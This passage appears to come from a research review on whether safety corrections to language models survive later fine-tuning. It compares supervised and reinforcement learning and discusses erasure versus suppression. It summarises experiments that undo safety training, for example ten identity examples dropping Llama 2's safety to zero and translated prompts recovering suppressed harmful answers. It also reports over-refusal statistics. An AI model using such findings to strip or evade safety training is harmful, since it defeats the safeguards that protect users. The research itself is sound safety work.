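where ρ is the curvature of the valley in its steepest direction. The same movement does more damage in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Training on toxic statements and social bias ended in narrower valleys than the ordinary tasks did, and across the six tasks ρ accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. With so few tasks this is suggestive evidence, but it would explain why two corrections that work equally well on the day of training can last for different lengths of time.

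The losses also differed between social groups. Accuracy on toxic and harmless statements about Muslims fell the most after each of the three ordinary tasks, by up to 10.1 points more than the average over 13 groups. Statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were among the five worst affected each time. The largest of 13 differences will partly reflect chance, and all three runs started from the same safety-trained model, but the fact that the same groups were affected each time suggests a real pattern.

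A short third round of fine-tuning usually repaired the damage. With 5% of the original safety data, about 113 examples, the model nearly recovered its earlier safety accuracy and lost little performance on the ordinary task.

When a model first sees the material also matters. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained small language models on web text, trained them on texts about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In some runs they also mixed music texts into the pretraining data. This early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music texts before the chemistry fine-tuning, but it reduced how much they forgot afterwards. The more music texts the models had seen in pretraining, the less they forgot.

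Those models had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a stricter test in which every model saw each music text exactly once. The more of these texts they moved into pretraining, the worse the model was at music before the chemistry round. After that round, models retained music best if they had seen at least some of the texts in pretraining. The researchers measured only prediction error on ordinary texts, in models of up to 1 billion weights, so it is unclear whether refusals behave the same way. If they do, a test taken right after a correction would be a poor guide to how long the correction lasts. Developers can't add a correction to pretraining that has already happened, but they could include old corrections in the pretraining data of their next model.

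### When the next round corrects another safety fault

In the experiments so far, the round that weakened safety always taught an ordinary task, by supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. A developer who repairs one failure after another needs experiments that correct one safety fault, then a second, and then test the first again. Such experiments are rare. Only two of the safety studies here, one from 2024 and one from 2025, followed one safety correction with another. The 2026 experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado and of Bach and colleagues used ordinary tasks in every later round.

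In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) corrected Llama 2's chat model in three steps. The first step dealt with drugs and weapons, the second with animal abuse, and the third with misinformation about ethics, law and safety. Each step used 1,000 training examples, all from its own category.

Their method, SafePatching, calculates one change to the weights that makes harmful answers less likely and another that makes refusals less likely. It then adds a small part of each to the model. They compared it with three methods that only train the model away from harmful answers while trying to keep its general abilities. The table gives averages over the three steps.

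| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 24.8% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| SafePatching | 8.4% | 4.3% | 5.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 27.1% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 3.8% | 18.5% | 3.95 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0% | 99.5% | 2.88 |

SafePatching made the model safer over the sequence without making it less useful. But an average over three steps doesn't show how much of the correction for drugs and weapons was left after the step on misinformation. The sequence is also an easy test of forgetting, because all three corrections teach the model to refuse, and training it to refuse in one category should, if anything, help it refuse in the others.

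Retention can be a misleading measure, as the last row of the table shows. The model in that row gave no harmful answers, so it counts as having kept all its safety corrections, but it did this by refusing almost everything.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of attack and defense. In each round, one language model searched for requests that would get a harmful answer out of a second, and Wang and colleagues then trained the second model to refuse them. They also tested it on six sets of harmful requests that they had collected before the first round. The average attack success rate on these fell from 12.5% at the start to 0.2% after the first round and zero after the second. (Their table gives the starting average as 15.0%, apparently because they divided the total by five instead of six.)

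To reduce forgetting, Wang and colleagues started each round of repair from the original model, not the repaired one, and trained it on the collection of successful attacks. This procedure is closer to Lin and colleagues' joint training on all errors than to sequential fine-tuning. The first round's corrections were completely intact after the second round, which shows that one model can hold both. It doesn't show what would have happened to the first round's corrections under sequential fine-tuning.

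Starting again each time is a practical remedy for a developer who has kept the original model and all the examples, but every round repeats the work of the earlier ones. Starting again also doesn't protect skills that the examples leave out. The average over Wang and colleagues' general tests hardly changed over the two rounds, but the score on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and the score on one programming test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%.

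### Corrections that pull against each other

Developers correct models both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones, and one correction can undo the other. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's attempts to protect safety show how large this effect can be. They added the same 500 examples to every round, pairing 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained some models on these responses and others to match the starting model's logits on the same examples, a technique called distillation. The table gives averages for Mistral over three of the six orders.

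| What Mistral-7B trained on | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (starting model) | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| The three tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and starting model's logits | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks, supplied answers and logits | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but afterward the model refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests, up from 13.0%, even though 30% of the added examples showed it answering harmless requests. The method went beyond replay, because the 500 examples came from a public dataset instead of Mistral's original safety training, and the model ended up far safer than it had started. In effect, every round repeated a new correction, which made the model worse at answering harmless requests that it had mostly answered before.

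The first-order rule suggests that this happens because a harmful request and a harmless one may share most of their words. K between them is then large, so a change in the refusal score of one carries over to the other. Suppose training raises the refusal score of a harmful request by 4, and 70% of the increase carries over to a similar harmless request that the model had a 13% chance of refusing. The harmless request's score rises by 2.8, which raises its chance of being refused to about 71%.

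Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed the mixture to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and tested it in two orders, using both the supplied answers and the logits. Over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points, to about 50%, while the attack success rate rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the model still refused nearly four times as many of the hard harmless requests as it had at the start.

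Matching the logits had a smaller effect because it preserves the starting model's behavior, including its faults, rather than correcting it. Mistral had complied with half of the harmful requests before the experiment and still complied with nearly half afterward. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, where the model had just learned to refuse, the same distillation technique kept the attack success rate at 0.5% to 0.7%.

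Distillation can still cause over-refusal if the stored examples are all harmful requests, as they were in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. They measured over-refusal in a harder version of the experiment, in which a tenth of the later training data was harmful. The model then refused 9% to 16% of harmless but risky-sounding requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar trade-off with a method that stores no examples and instead adjusts the weights after training. It lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

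The two goals don't always conflict. SafePatching reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. One of Alssum and colleagues' methods keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to that of the safety-trained model. In their harder test, the attack success rate with this method was between 2.1% and 4.3%, and the model refused at most 3.0% of the harmless requests. But the attack success rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the mathematics training data was harmful instead of a tenth.

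Tests of the new task would not reveal any of this. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral's average score on Python code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever way they trained it.

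## Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning as the later round

In almost all the language-model experiments so far, the later round was supervised. Several studies since 2025 have found that reinforcement learning undoes less of what a model learned before than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

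A method can forget less just by learning less, so one study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses. The pattern was the same in a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

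### Distance from the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the new one, measured on the new task. For a single question it is

KL = sum over all answers of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Suppose the original model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the new model answers each half the time. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the new model instead answers "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80%, it is about 0.83.

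The most thorough test of whether KL divergence predicts forgetting used a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. After further training on the digits, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. A developer can calculate KL without any data from the old tasks, so it would be very useful if the relation held generally.

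### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the right answer to a question is 4, and the original model writes "4" 40% of the time, "four" 10% and "5" 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "four" whenever the model produces either one, so their four-to-one ratio tends to persist. At 99% accuracy, the model would write "4" about 79% of the time and "four" about 20%, and its KL divergence from the original would be 1.6. Supervised training on a dataset in which the answer is always "four" could produce the same accuracy with 98% "four" and 1% "4", which would give a divergence of 3.2.

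Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution nearest to the starting model. The proof measures nearness by KL divergence with the old and new models swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions, so the theorem explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

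Supervised fine-tuning can also cause less forgetting when the training answers are close to the model's own outputs. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers written by a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma 3 model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's.

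### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on following instructions, on general knowledge, or on Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. The answers used for supervised training came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows, in percentage points, the two larger models' gains on the new task and their average losses on the other tasks, which included two safety tests.

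| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

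GRPO lost less in every row. On instructions it also gained less, but on Countdown it gained more than twice as much.

Chen and colleagues then left out the penalty that GRPO often includes for moving away from the starting model. This made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with the group's average. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO and forgot similarly little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results like GRPO's, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning. Both groups conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data, meaning answers that the model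 generates during training.

Training on a model's own answers apparently limits forgetting only if the answers are recent. When Chen and colleagues generated answers once, from the initial model, supervised training on the correct ones still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting.

The KL account does not easily explain the failure with old answers. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the original model's correct answers gives the nearest fully correct distribution, so training on those answers should cause very little forgetting. But after training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. Its KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so it had evidently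 not stayed near the target distribution. It may have memorized particular answers, since it saw at most five per question.

KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, where its correlation with the losses was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For the smallest Llama model, supervised training on Countdown produced a divergence about 20 times as large as training on instructions did, yet the model lost 24.2 points after Countdown and 26.2 after instructions.

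### Longer sequences and difficult questions

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Final accuracy on a task was on average 10.4 points below its best level with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On school science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

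Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, so the comparison isn't even. GRPO also learned one task much less well, scoring 41.3% on questions about pathology images, compared with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the loss from supervised fine-tuning had little to do with the sequence. Training on all seven tasks at once lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 14.3 points, almost as much as the 16.9 points lost when the tasks were learned one at a time.

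Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to the questions it skips. If all the model's answers to a question get the same reward, none is better than average, and the reward doesn't change the weights. GRPO therefore skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues' method of training on correct answers caused about as little forgetting, even though it keeps training on questions the model always gets right, so skipping those can't be essential. But their method also doesn't train on questions the model always gets wrong, so skipping those could still be part of the explanation.

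A developer may need to teach a model to refuse requests for threatening letters. If the model never refuses them, reinforcement learning has no refusal to reward, and the developer must first provide examples or some other source of refusals. Chen and colleagues also found a limit in a simulation that represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a distribution. Reinforcement learning could usually move the new peak without disturbing the old one, but the model began to forget when the target was far from its initial outputs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar two-peak model, the best solution for this kind of training keeps the old peak's full share, assuming the training target already includes the old behavior.

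### Gentler supervised training

Some of the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning was avoidable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in which Llama 8B had lost 38.5 points after learning general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting. They also trained a Qwen model on science and then on tool use. By changing only the settings of the second round, they got the model to learn tool use and retain what it had learned in science.

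Developers normally choose the settings that give the best score on the new task, but this can increase forgetting. In Joshi and colleagues' science experiments, choosing settings this way added 2.2 points to the gain from supervised fine-tuning and 7.1 points to the loss of earlier abilities. Jin and Ren's models also lost many of their earlier corrections when trained at a higher learning rate.

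On-policy training still had an advantage on one difficult task, questions from the American bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points on earlier abilities, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

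Their objection is strong against comparisons that used a single supervised learning rate, such as Lai and colleagues'. It is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which tried five, although even lower rates might have narrowed the gap. Harmful runs are also hard for developers to detect. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the new task's error and in the movement of the weights, but neither separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones, so they had to test the old abilities directly.

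Harmon and colleagues audited released models and found similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement learning. The models also differed in their data and settings, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, it is a reason not to expect the advantage seen in experiments to appear in every product.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) question whether KL divergence is the right explanation. They found that a Qwen model kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though its KL divergence was larger. However, they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so their result is a weak test of Shenfeld and colleagues' claim.

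### Whether closeness protects a correction

A small KL divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee that uses KL on the old task:

fall in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the length of the answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of 100 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a D of 0.0002 limits the fall in reward to 0.1. A D of 0.02 raises the limit to 1, which is uninformative because the reward can't fall by more than that anyway. A small KL divergence on the new task limits the fall on the old task only if the new data are similar enough to the old.

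A recent correction may also be a very small change. If it raised the chance of the right answer from 45% to 55%, undoing it requires a KL divergence of only 0.02 on that question. If it had raised the chance to 99%, returning it to 45% would require about 0.74. KL is averaged over many questions, so the average can stay low even when the model changes its answers to the few that a correction covers.

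The choice of which earlier model to keep the new one close to also matters. If a developer penalizes distance from a model that predates the correction, training pushes the new model back toward the fault.

### Safety training designed to last

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the earlier round instead of the later one. Their method, FRPO, tries to keep the reward high not only for the current model but for every model within a chosen KL distance of it. This leads to a modified version of GRPO that maximizes

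−λ × ln(average of e^(−reward/λ))

A small λ gives bad answers more weight. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.9 for its answer to a harmful request, while another gets a reward of 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Ordinary GRPO optimizes the average reward, which is 0.9 for both. With λ at 0.2, the first model still scores 0.9, but the second scores only 0.45. If a model occasionally gives a harmful answer, a small shift in its probabilities is enough to make it give many more.

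Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models to answer 1,000 harmful requests safely and 1,000 harmless ones helpfully, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. Safety declined as KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, but more slowly after FRPO than after GRPO. After the mathematics round, the FRPO and GRPO versions of Mistral scored similarly on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, so FRPO had not simply prevented the model from learning.

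A second experiment measures retention more clearly. A Qwen model was trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then on code by supervised fine-tuning. When the mathematics round used GRPO, the code round lowered the mathematics score from 73.0% to 42.3%, so the model kept about 58% of its original score. When the mathematics round used FRPO with λ at 2, the score fell from the same starting point to 64.5%, and the model kept about 88%. The two models scored almost the same on code. Using reinforcement learning in the earlier round was not enough on its own to preserve the skill.

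When the later round used reinforcement learning to reward the safety-trained Mistral models for helpfulness, safety fell in every version. The models learned to write longer responses, and their answers to harmful requests became more detailed. On-policy training doesn't protect a correction when the new reward favors the behavior that the correction removed. FRPO preserved more safety here too, but with somewhat smaller gains in helpfulness.

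Among safety-training runs that left helpfulness intact, FRPO models that had moved further from their starting point stayed safer after later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues think this is because a tight limit on movement leaves too little room to find a robust solution. If so, a developer who makes each new correction as small as possible to protect earlier ones may also make the new one easier to undo.

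## Tests of whether the earlier behavior is erased or only suppressed

In the weekday example, the model solved 95 problems after its first correction and 76 after its second. The test can't show why it failed the other 19. The second correction may have destroyed something the model needs to solve them, or the model may still have it but no longer use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by retraining the model briefly, changing the prompt or inspecting the model's internal activations.

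### Relearning, prompting and inspection

The relearning test derives from the savings measure used in the early simulations. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applies it to models trained to reason through problems. One model had trained repeatedly on the same solutions, and its accuracy was 59.3% after later instruction tuning. A single update on examples of reasoning raised that to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap. The researchers had decided in advance that closing three quarters of the gap in five updates would count as evidence of suppression. The same updates barely changed a model that had trained on the solutions only once, so they probably didn't add much that was new.

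A prompt test looks for the earlier behavior by changing the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the new data. They made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating them out of English, and recovered some of the abilities the models had seemed to lose. They also recovered harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

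Translation is a fairly clean test because it adds no information about the answer, but the effects of instructions are harder to interpret. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at withholding unwanted advice in 30 supportive conversations, and that a single instruction not to advise unless asked restored the earlier level. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 still had the ability, but they don't claim that training had suppressed it. A model that follows instructions well might comply even if it had never had the habit. Similarly, a prompt that tells a model to count all five weekdays doesn't test whether it retains an earlier correction.

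A failed prompt test doesn't prove that the earlier behavior was erased. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, forcing the drilled model to reason recovered 41% of its extra loss after instruction tuning, but only 6.5% after training on answers without reasoning. A few retraining updates worked in both cases.

Inspection compares the model's internal activations before and after the later round of fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language that had six ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three. But when a dropped form appeared in a prompt, the internal activations still matched those for the remaining forms, and the models still predicted correctly what came next. This ability began to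 fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

### Invented people and spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, controlled which facts a model learned and when. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a question format but no new facts. Next, they fine-tuned it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people, so it had to learn new facts as well.

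Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of a 62,500-step round. To test whether the model had also lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at many points, trained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. A copy that had lost the facts needed for the tested half should have scored close to zero, since it wasn't retrained on those questions. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the round scored 96%.

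Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model loses task alignment, the link between a kind of question and the knowledge that answers it, well before it loses the knowledge. The weight changes support this. The first 150 steps mostly changed the weights along the same directions as the earlier question training, while later steps changed them along different directions, especially in the lower layers. The collapse still occurred with other optimizers and learning rates, in some cases only after thousands of steps, so it wasn't just instability at the start of a round. It was much weaker when each later round covered only 20 or 200 people.

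The table compares several ways of running the later round. Every method reached at least 99% on the new questions.

| Later round | Old questions right afterward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 13.5% |
| Lower layers frozen | 44.2% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6% |

Freezing layers raised the share of correct old answers from 11% to 44%, which is useful because it requires no old data. More than half of the old answers were still wrong, though, even though nearly all the facts were recoverable. Freezing also limits what the model can learn. When Zheng and colleagues edited facts in a Llama 3 model in ten batches, freezing the lowest layer after the first batch raised the final success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing the lowest six layers throughout reduced it to 51.5%.

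For their safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues used Llama 2's chat model, which gave no harmful answers on their test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those, which raised its score to about 99%. When they froze the lowest six layers during the identity training, the model complied with only about 1% of harmful requests afterward.

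This is weaker evidence of survival than the biography experiment. Ten refusals might teach a model to refuse even if none of its safety training remained, because refusals are much alike, whereas learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. A stronger test would give the same ten examples to a model without safety training and check how both models treat harmless requests. Freezing, too, may have kept the model safe partly by preventing it from learning the new identity.

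### How facts can disappear and come back

In some experiments, a model regains its recall of old facts while training only on new ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without replay, and then declined slowly without recovering again.

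Suppose the old answers are companies in two groups, A and B, and all the people in the new round work for B companies. For someone from the earlier round who works for an A company, the correct company scores 5, the other A companies score at most 3, and the best B company scores 2. Early in the new round, training raises the scores of B companies for everyone, say by 4. The best B company now scores 6, so the model gives it as the answer. But the correct company still leads the other A companies by at least 2, so the information that distinguishes it from them has survived.

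Palit and colleagues attribute the recovery to normalization, which keeps the overall size of the network's activations fixed. A large shift shared by all inputs therefore leaves less of the activations to represent what is specific to each person. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline. When the new answers came from both groups, the shared shift largely canceled out and only slow forgetting remained.

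In a test of the explanation, subtracting the shared shift in a model trained on the synthetic data eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts. If the mechanism also applies to behavior, a training round containing only refusals should produce a strong shared shift, because all its answers are of one kind. Mixing in ordinary answers would weaken the shift.

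Luo and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the old behavior is suppressed is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number before its internal representations fade is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the steps to suppression and quadruples the steps to erasure. A developer who halves the rate and trains for twice as many steps would teach the model about the same new behavior while going half as far toward erasing the old one. They also saw suppression come before erasure in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one, though the exact scaling may not hold for large commercial models.

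### Words missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output weights. These convert the model's final activations, h, into a score for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Every token t has its own list of weights, and the gradient for that list is

(p − 1) × h if t is the correct next token

p × h if it is not

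where p is the probability the model gives to t. Each training step therefore raises the score of the correct token in that context and lowers the others. A token that never appears in the new data only ever gets lowered.

These pushes are tiny because p is usually tiny, but a common optimizer called Adam enlarges them. Leaving aside a separate term that shrinks the weights, its step is

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

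Here m is a running average of the gradient and √v is its typical size. If the gradient always points the same way, m and √v are about equal, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate however small the gradient is. The constant ε limits this, but at its usual value of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ still moves at 83% of the full rate. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the same weight moves at 0.05% of the full rate.

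Han and colleagues trained models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. In five of the six models tested this way, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the body of the network removed almost none. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output weights alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and these models generally learned Korean as well as they had without the change. An eighth, smaller model collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it.

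The effect of freezing weights depends on the new data. When two Pythia models were fine-tuned on English instructions, which share much of their vocabulary with the old text, freezing the output weights removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removed 28% and 40% but slowed learning. Vocabulary overlap may also explain why freezing the lower layers helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment but worsened both forgetting and learning in a Korean experiment by Han and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues used the same lists of names, cities and employers for the invented people in both question rounds, so few words were missing from the later round.

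A developer can estimate this risk before training by measuring how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new data. For one Pythia model, that share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order. The share did not reliably predict the amount of forgetting across different models.

Even with damage confined to the output weights, Han and colleagues recovered less than 5% of the loss by removing the shared drift after training. They found that other changes to the same weights had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes unbalanced. Palit and colleagues had more success with a single direction, but they were restoring specific facts and edited the weight updates differently. Neither result rules out a quick recovery through retraining on old data.

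A later round of fine-tuning on programming data might contain few of the words a model uses to decline a request, so the model's scores for those words could drift down. Nobody seems to have tested whether corrections disappear this way. This explanation is much less likely if the later round consists of ordinary English conversation.

### A direction linked to refusal

A reliable internal sign of a correction would spare developers some behavioral testing. Earlier research linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, roughly the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that preserving this direction did not predict which models stayed safe.

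Matching the starting model's logits kept the direction closer to its original position than training on supplied refusals did, but the models trained on supplied refusals gave fewer harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the direction, and those models became less safe. The direction could therefore move whether safety improved or declined. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured it in only one layer per model, so a broader internal measure might do better. Developers can't yet use this measure instead of testing models with harmful and harmless requests.

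### Cheap repairs and unnoticed faults

Spurious forgetting leaves a model's knowledge intact but can still undo corrections. The model in the weekday example could already multiply and add before its first correction. The correction taught it to apply those skills to a certain kind of problem, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues mean by task alignment. In their experiment, later training removed task alignment first. A correction that supplies a missing fact may be different, but many corrections teach the model when to use an ability it already has.

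If the later round has only suppressed a correction, restoring it often takes few examples. Ten refusals were enough for Zheng and colleagues' model, and Ung and colleagues needed about 113 examples to restore most of the safety accuracy in theirs. But someone has to notice the loss first. If a correction stops working in a March release and the developer doesn't rerun the old test until June, users get wrong answers for three months, even if the repair takes ten minutes. Retention measured without retraining is therefore the right measure of what users experience, while relearning speed indicates how much work the developer will need to do to repair the loss.

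Both Palit and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found a slow loss in addition to the fast one, so a correction that is easy to restore at first may eventually have to be retaught from the beginning if it stays suppressed through many later rounds.

### Return of the original fault

A correction may also have only suppressed the fault it was meant to remove. Luo and colleagues conclude this about safety training, and Kotha and colleagues provide direct evidence for it by recovering harmful answers through translation. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models unlearn material, makes the related point that a model can stop giving an answer but keep the underlying ability, so rewording the question or harmless later training may bring the answer back.

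Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return models to their pretrained behavior. They treat a model as a compressed record of all its training data. In their theorem, adding a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that earlier dataset's size. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and a correction used 2 million, the fit to the correction would worsen about a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

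The theorem may not describe sequential fine-tuning well because it treats the datasets as if the model compressed them together, ignoring their order. Zheng and colleagues' ten identity examples overrode training on a much larger set of safety data, which would be surprising if dataset size alone determined influence. Ji and colleagues also assume that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they list as a limitation.

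Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the errors were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). They take this as evidence that moving a model back toward pretraining is easier than moving it away. But the later copies had also been trained on more of this kind of data, which could lower their error whichever way they were being moved.

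In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The decline then leveled off, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behavior. Safety also fell faster at first in versions of TinyLlama that had more pretraining. Reversion to pretrained behavior can explain a faster fall, but it doesn't obviously explain why models with more safety training ended up less safe.

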